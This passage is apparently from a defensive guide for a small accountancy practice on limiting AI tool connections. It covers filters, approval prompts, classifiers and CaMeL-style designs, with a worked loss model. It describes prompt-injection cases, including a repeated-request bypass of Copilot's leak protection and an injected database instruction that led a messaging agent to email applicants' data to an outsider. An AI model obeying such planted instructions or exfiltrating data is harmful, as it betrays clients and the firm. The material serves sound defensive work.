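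British businesses report similar old problems. DSIT and the Home Office found that 38% of businesses had experienced phishing and 12% had seen someone impersonate the firm or its staff, while 1% reported ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays. Ransomware is rare in that survey but can be very expensive. Verizon found that the median ransom paid was $139,875 and that 48% of breaches, across organisations of all sizes, involved ransomware. According to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, small and medium-sized businesses made up 96% of the known ransomware victims in Verizon's data.

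Being small or obscure offers little protection. Verizon, quoted in Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*, describes many of these attacks as opportunistic and says that compromised credentials or unpatched devices at the edge of victims' networks mattered more than the victims' industry or revenue.

One of Verizon's figures does support putting the note-taker near the top, since a third party was involved in 55% of the breaches at small and medium-sized businesses. That figure covers suppliers of all kinds, but an AI supplier that stores tokens adds to the same exposure. Verizon also found that many third parties are slow to fix problems in their own cloud accounts. Only 23% had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication, and resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and permissions took almost eight months.

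The practice can list these ordinary risks alongside its AI connections and rank all the jobs by loss avoided per hour of work. Only 47% of British businesses require two-factor authentication, according to DSIT and the Home Office. If the practice doesn't, turning it on for staff mailboxes should probably come first, even though it would not stop a thief who already has the note-taker's token.

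## Reducing the exposure of a connection

A security measure can stop an attack by removing a link from its path, limit what a successful attack reaches, or make each attempt less likely to work. The office manager should usually look first for a link to remove, because hostile text cannot restore it, however persuasive the text is. If a measure only lowers the odds of success, the attacker can try again.

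### Removing a link

Disconnecting an unused tool protects against all three kinds of failure, because the tool stops reading text, its token stops working and its connector stops running. This takes a few minutes. The manager must also revoke the grant, because deleting the connection in the AI tool can leave a working token behind.

If staff need the tools, the practice can use one assistant to read outside mail and another to read private records. Splitting the chat assistant this way cut its combinations on the practice's map from 36 to 8. This is less convenient, because an accountant answering a client's question has to use both assistants. The accountant may also paste the client's email, with any instruction hidden in it, into the assistant that reads records.

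Turning off write actions is quicker. The assistant can still draft an email, but a person has to send it. The manager needs to recheck this setting because suppliers add new actions. According to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot's connectors to outside services were read-only until Microsoft announced in its release notes of 1 December 2026 that they could create, change and delete content. Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a tool. An administrator can turn connectors off in the Microsoft 365 admin center, under Copilot > Connectors > Your connections.

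Web searches and page requests can still carry data out, so the firm may also need to block these routes. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting for this. With the setting on, web browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's site. Deep research, agent mode and file downloads stop working. On personal accounts and self-serve ChatGPT Business accounts, the setting also blocks live access to connected apps and changes in them where these conflict with its protections.

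Staff lose some useful features in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as unnecessary for most users. A hostile file can still cause a false answer when the mode is on, and the mode does not affect network access in Codex. Users can also turn it off for a single chat, which makes it a weak control for a whole firm.

Partial blocks are easier to get around. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that Varonis had extracted data from the consumer version of Copilot with an attack called Reprompt. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request, so a repeated request got through. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

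### Shrinking what an attacker can reach

| Measure | How it works | Cost to a small firm | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | The token allows fewer kinds of action | An hour or two per connection, if the supplier offers a narrower grant | Theft of whatever the token still covers |
| A separate account for the AI tool | The tool signs in as an account that can open only chosen folders | Possibly an extra licence, and time to share the folders | Anyone who uses the tool can see whatever its account can see |
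| Administrator approval for new apps | Employees request an app and the administrator decides | Someone has to answer requests promptly | Existing grants, browser extensions, local agents and API keys |
| Short-lived tokens | A stolen token soon stops working | More logins, and the supplier usually decides | A thief who acts quickly or also has a refresh token |

The evidence for these measures comes from incidents rather than controlled tests. At Vercel, administrator approval might have stopped the employee's "Allow All" grant, and a narrower scope would have given the thief less access. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant could not have opened the table of tokens if it had used the support staff's account.

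### Filters and model training

An injection filter has to tell hostile instructions in outside text from useful ones, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested filters on 60 tasks that include helpful instructions of this kind, with 560 attack cases. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Filter | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
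|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard blocked nearly all the attacks, but they also blocked nearly all ordinary work. PromptGuard 2 did not disrupt ordinary work but missed many attacks. When it did detect one, it discarded everything the tool had returned, including the information the task needed.

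Training the model to resist injection gave a better balance of usefulness and security in the same tests. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, completed 55% of tasks when there was no attack, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. The ordinary Llama model completed 10% of tasks, and 12% of attacks succeeded.

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones resist such attacks much better. For a small firm, choosing a recent model is probably the cheapest way to make a successful attack less likely, since it may cost nothing beyond the subscription. However, a supplier can still send some requests to an older model. A separate filter is harder to justify because the firm would have to tune it and deal with the work it blocks.

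### How often people catch a dangerous action

Many products rely on the user to approve risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well this works. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

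Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Willison points out that the classifier would still have let the other 11% through.

A human check on top of the classifier would have added little. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own work. People did better in a browser game from ScaleX. *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (The AI Marketing Collective, 2026) reports that the average player missed one threat in three over 409,000 decisions. Players also blocked one harmless command 45% of the time. They had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, so they were probably more alert than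 someone trying to finish an invoice.

The practice manager had estimated that approval prompts would halve the chat assistant's content losses and save £340 a year. The saving would be about £92 if staff catch 13.6% of harmful requests and about £453 if they catch two-thirds. Turning the actions off takes about the same time and does not rely on staff spotting harmful requests.

Approval works better when people are rarely asked for it. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A firm should therefore require approval only for a few serious actions, such as changing a client's bank details.

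The classifier has its own weaknesses. In August, wunderwuzzi reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. In a separate injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the test had little room to show what the classifier adds, because the attacks targeted an older model and only 0.09% on average succeeded against the recent models without auto mode.

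On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Team plan the following week. A firm that wants its staff to approve actions themselves should check which mode they are using.

### Designs that separate control from data

Filters, training and approval all depend on someone or something recognising an attack. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, instead prevents outside text from choosing the assistant's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor, explains that CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for the total of this week's invoices to go to the owner by email:

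```text
files  = search the drive for this week's invoices
totals = ask the reading model for the total on each file
send mail to the owner with the sum of totals
```

Ordinary software runs the program, and the model that reads the invoices has no tools. Text hidden in an invoice can therefore make that model report a wrong total, but it cannot add a step to the program that emails the customer list. The software also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record before every tool call.

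*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. The protected agent used nearly three times as much text, which makes each task more expensive.

CaMeL does much worse when an assistant cannot plan the whole task in advance. It completed none of the 60 tasks in the AgentDyn tests, because each one required the assistant to read something before deciding what to do next. A request such as "Deal with whatever this client is asking for" is the same sort of task. DRIFT, a design that can revise its plan, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let 1% of attacks succeed.

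Separation can also fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each agent used CaMeL. An instruction hidden in the database reached the coordinator as data, but the coordinator included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The practice would face the same danger if its mail assistant could give tasks to its records assistant.

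The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately between agents. The next table gives the average results for five models. The attack rates and the task losses come from different tests.

| Design | Successful attacks | Fewer tasks completed, all five models | Fewer tasks completed, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | | |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
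| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | About 14 points |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. On these figures, a firm with a recent model that adopted CaMeL would give up a lot of useful work for very little extra safety. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and a design like CaMeL is most useful against an attacker who adapts to the model.

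There is little evidence yet on how well such designs work against adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack.

Judging by the published products, a small firm cannot yet turn on this kind of protection in an ordinary office assistant. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental library that developers can build into their own agents. FIDES labels text as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and blocks tool calls that break the rules for those labels. If a developer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public.

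Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version that records who may read each piece of data. If an assistant reads one email that Alex and Priya can see and another that Alex and Marco can see, only Alex may read a reply based on both. The assistant cannot send that reply to Marco without asking. This would prevent accidental leaks between clients as well as attacks. Microsoft has built it into GitHub's command-line agent as an experiment, but that agent is for developers and is of little use to an accountant. The security company Sequrity.ai sells a related design, but its guide, *Single vs Dual LLM*, is also for developers. For now, an office manager can ask suppliers whether outside text can influence which actions their assistant takes.

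### Official advice for a firm without security staff

On 1 May 2026, CISA released joint guidance from six government agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry. A small firm can follow some of it:

| Advice | What the accountancy practice can do |
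|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Let them read and draft, but not pay, send or delete |
| Never grant broad or unrestricted access | Narrow the scopes and limit the folders |
| Give different functions to separate agents | Use separate accounts with different connections |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Turn most of these actions off and have a person do them |
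| Use credentials that expire when the job ends | Revoke unused grants every quarter, since suppliers control expiry |
| Monitor agents continuously and test them with simulated attacks | Ask the IT provider to review the logs that the products already keep |
| Start small and add access gradually | Connect a few people first |

The practice cannot fully follow the first piece of advice, because almost everything an accountant handles is sensitive. Following it literally would rule out connecting the assistant to client records. Limiting what the assistant can do is a compromise that leaves the risk of someone stealing the token.

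### The case for connecting less

The agencies also suggest looking for alternatives to agents, including dropping low-value processes. This is often good advice for a small firm, because even a weekly summary that nobody reads needs a token, a connector and someone to check both. Removing a connection also saves the firm the work of following the supplier's changes and breaches.

The usual objection to refusing AI tool connections is that staff will use personal accounts that the firm cannot see. Some indirect evidence supports this. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. A Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai although Vercel had no contract with the company. These cases show that people avoid inconvenient controls and adopt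 tools on their own, but they do not show that a refusal sends them to personal accounts.

Personal accounts also vary in how much they expose. If an employee pastes one letter into a personal chatbot, the supplier receives that letter, and the firm cannot delete it or track what happens to it. But the chatbot cannot search the mailbox or send the client list to anyone. An approved assistant with access to every mailbox could do more damage. The worst arrangement is a personal account linked to work mail, because it combines broad access with no oversight.

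The practice should therefore block unapproved connections while offering a good assistant that works without connections. It should answer requests for new tools quickly, ideally within a couple of days. However, blocking may not stop an employee from linking a personal account with an approved supplier.

### The practice's first day and first month

Suppose the staff survey shows that 15 of the 25 employees have never used the assistant's mail connection. The manager's first-day list, with invented times, is:

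1. Disconnect those 15 mailboxes and revoke their grants (1 hour).
2. Remove the note-taker's grant, reconnect it with read access to the calendar alone, and set it to send notes only to the partner (2 hours). If the supplier insists on full access, leave it disconnected.
3. Turn off the chat assistant's actions for sending, sharing, editing and deleting, and stop new actions from being available automatically (1 hour).
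4. Move the billing password out of the settings file and replace it (half an hour).
5. Mark the apps the practice wants to keep as trusted, then require an administrator's approval for new ones (1 hour).

Two-factor authentication still comes first if staff mailboxes lack it.

The first-month list is longer:

1. Turn off web access in the chat assistant, and give staff a separate assistant that can read the web but has no connection to the firm's data (4 hours).
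2. Limit the desktop agent to one client's folder at a time (3 hours).
3. Give the reporting assistant a database account that can read only what its reports need (2 hours).
4. Tell staff which tools they may use, what they may paste into them and how to request another (1 hour).

The two lists take 15.5 hours, about two working days. The manager has one day a month, so the IT provider could take on the desktop agent and the database account.

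### The new count and two new scores

The manager can now repeat the count, multiplying untrusted sources by private sources by exits:

| AI tool | Before | After the first day | After the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | 3 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Web-only assistant | Not in use | Not in use | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Note-taker | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
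| Desktop agent | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 13 | 1 |

A count of zero means that the manager knows of no exits from the tool. The map would not have shown the exits that Cato used in ReLeak. The count also does not change after some improvements, such as when 15 people disconnect their mailboxes or when the desktop agent can reach one client's files instead of everyone's.

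The expected yearly loss does reflect these changes. The next table shows the recalculated loss for the note-taker and the mail connection, assuming that the mailboxes are equally valuable and that closing the known exits cuts the chance of a successful injection from 0.1% to 0.02%. Like the original scores, all the figures are invented.

| Connection | Content | Credential | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
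| Note-taker, before | 5 × 0.1% × £4,000 = £20 | 3% × £40,000 = £1,200 | 0.5% × £40,000 = £200 | £1,420 |
| Note-taker, calendar only | 5 × 0.1% × £4,000 = £20 | 3% × £4,000 = £120 | 0.5% × £4,000 = £20 | £160 |
| Mail, before | 20 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £400 | 0.5% × £40,000 = £200 | 0.1% × £40,000 = £40 | £640 |
| Mail, 10 mailboxes | 8 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £160 | 0.5% × £16,000 = £80 | 0.1% × £16,000 = £16 | £256 |
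| Mail, 10 mailboxes and known exits closed | 8 × 0.02% × £20,000 = £32 | £80 | £16 | £128 |

Disconnecting the unused mailboxes takes an hour and saves £384 a year, because it reduces all three kinds of loss. Closing the exits then saves another £128 a year, all from reduced content losses.

However, the mailboxes are unlikely to be equally valuable. If the partners' mail accounts for nearly all of the possible loss and stays connected, the credential and software losses remain close to £240, and the mail total is about £272. Mail would then be the practice's most exposed connection, and the manager would have to ask the partners whether they need it.
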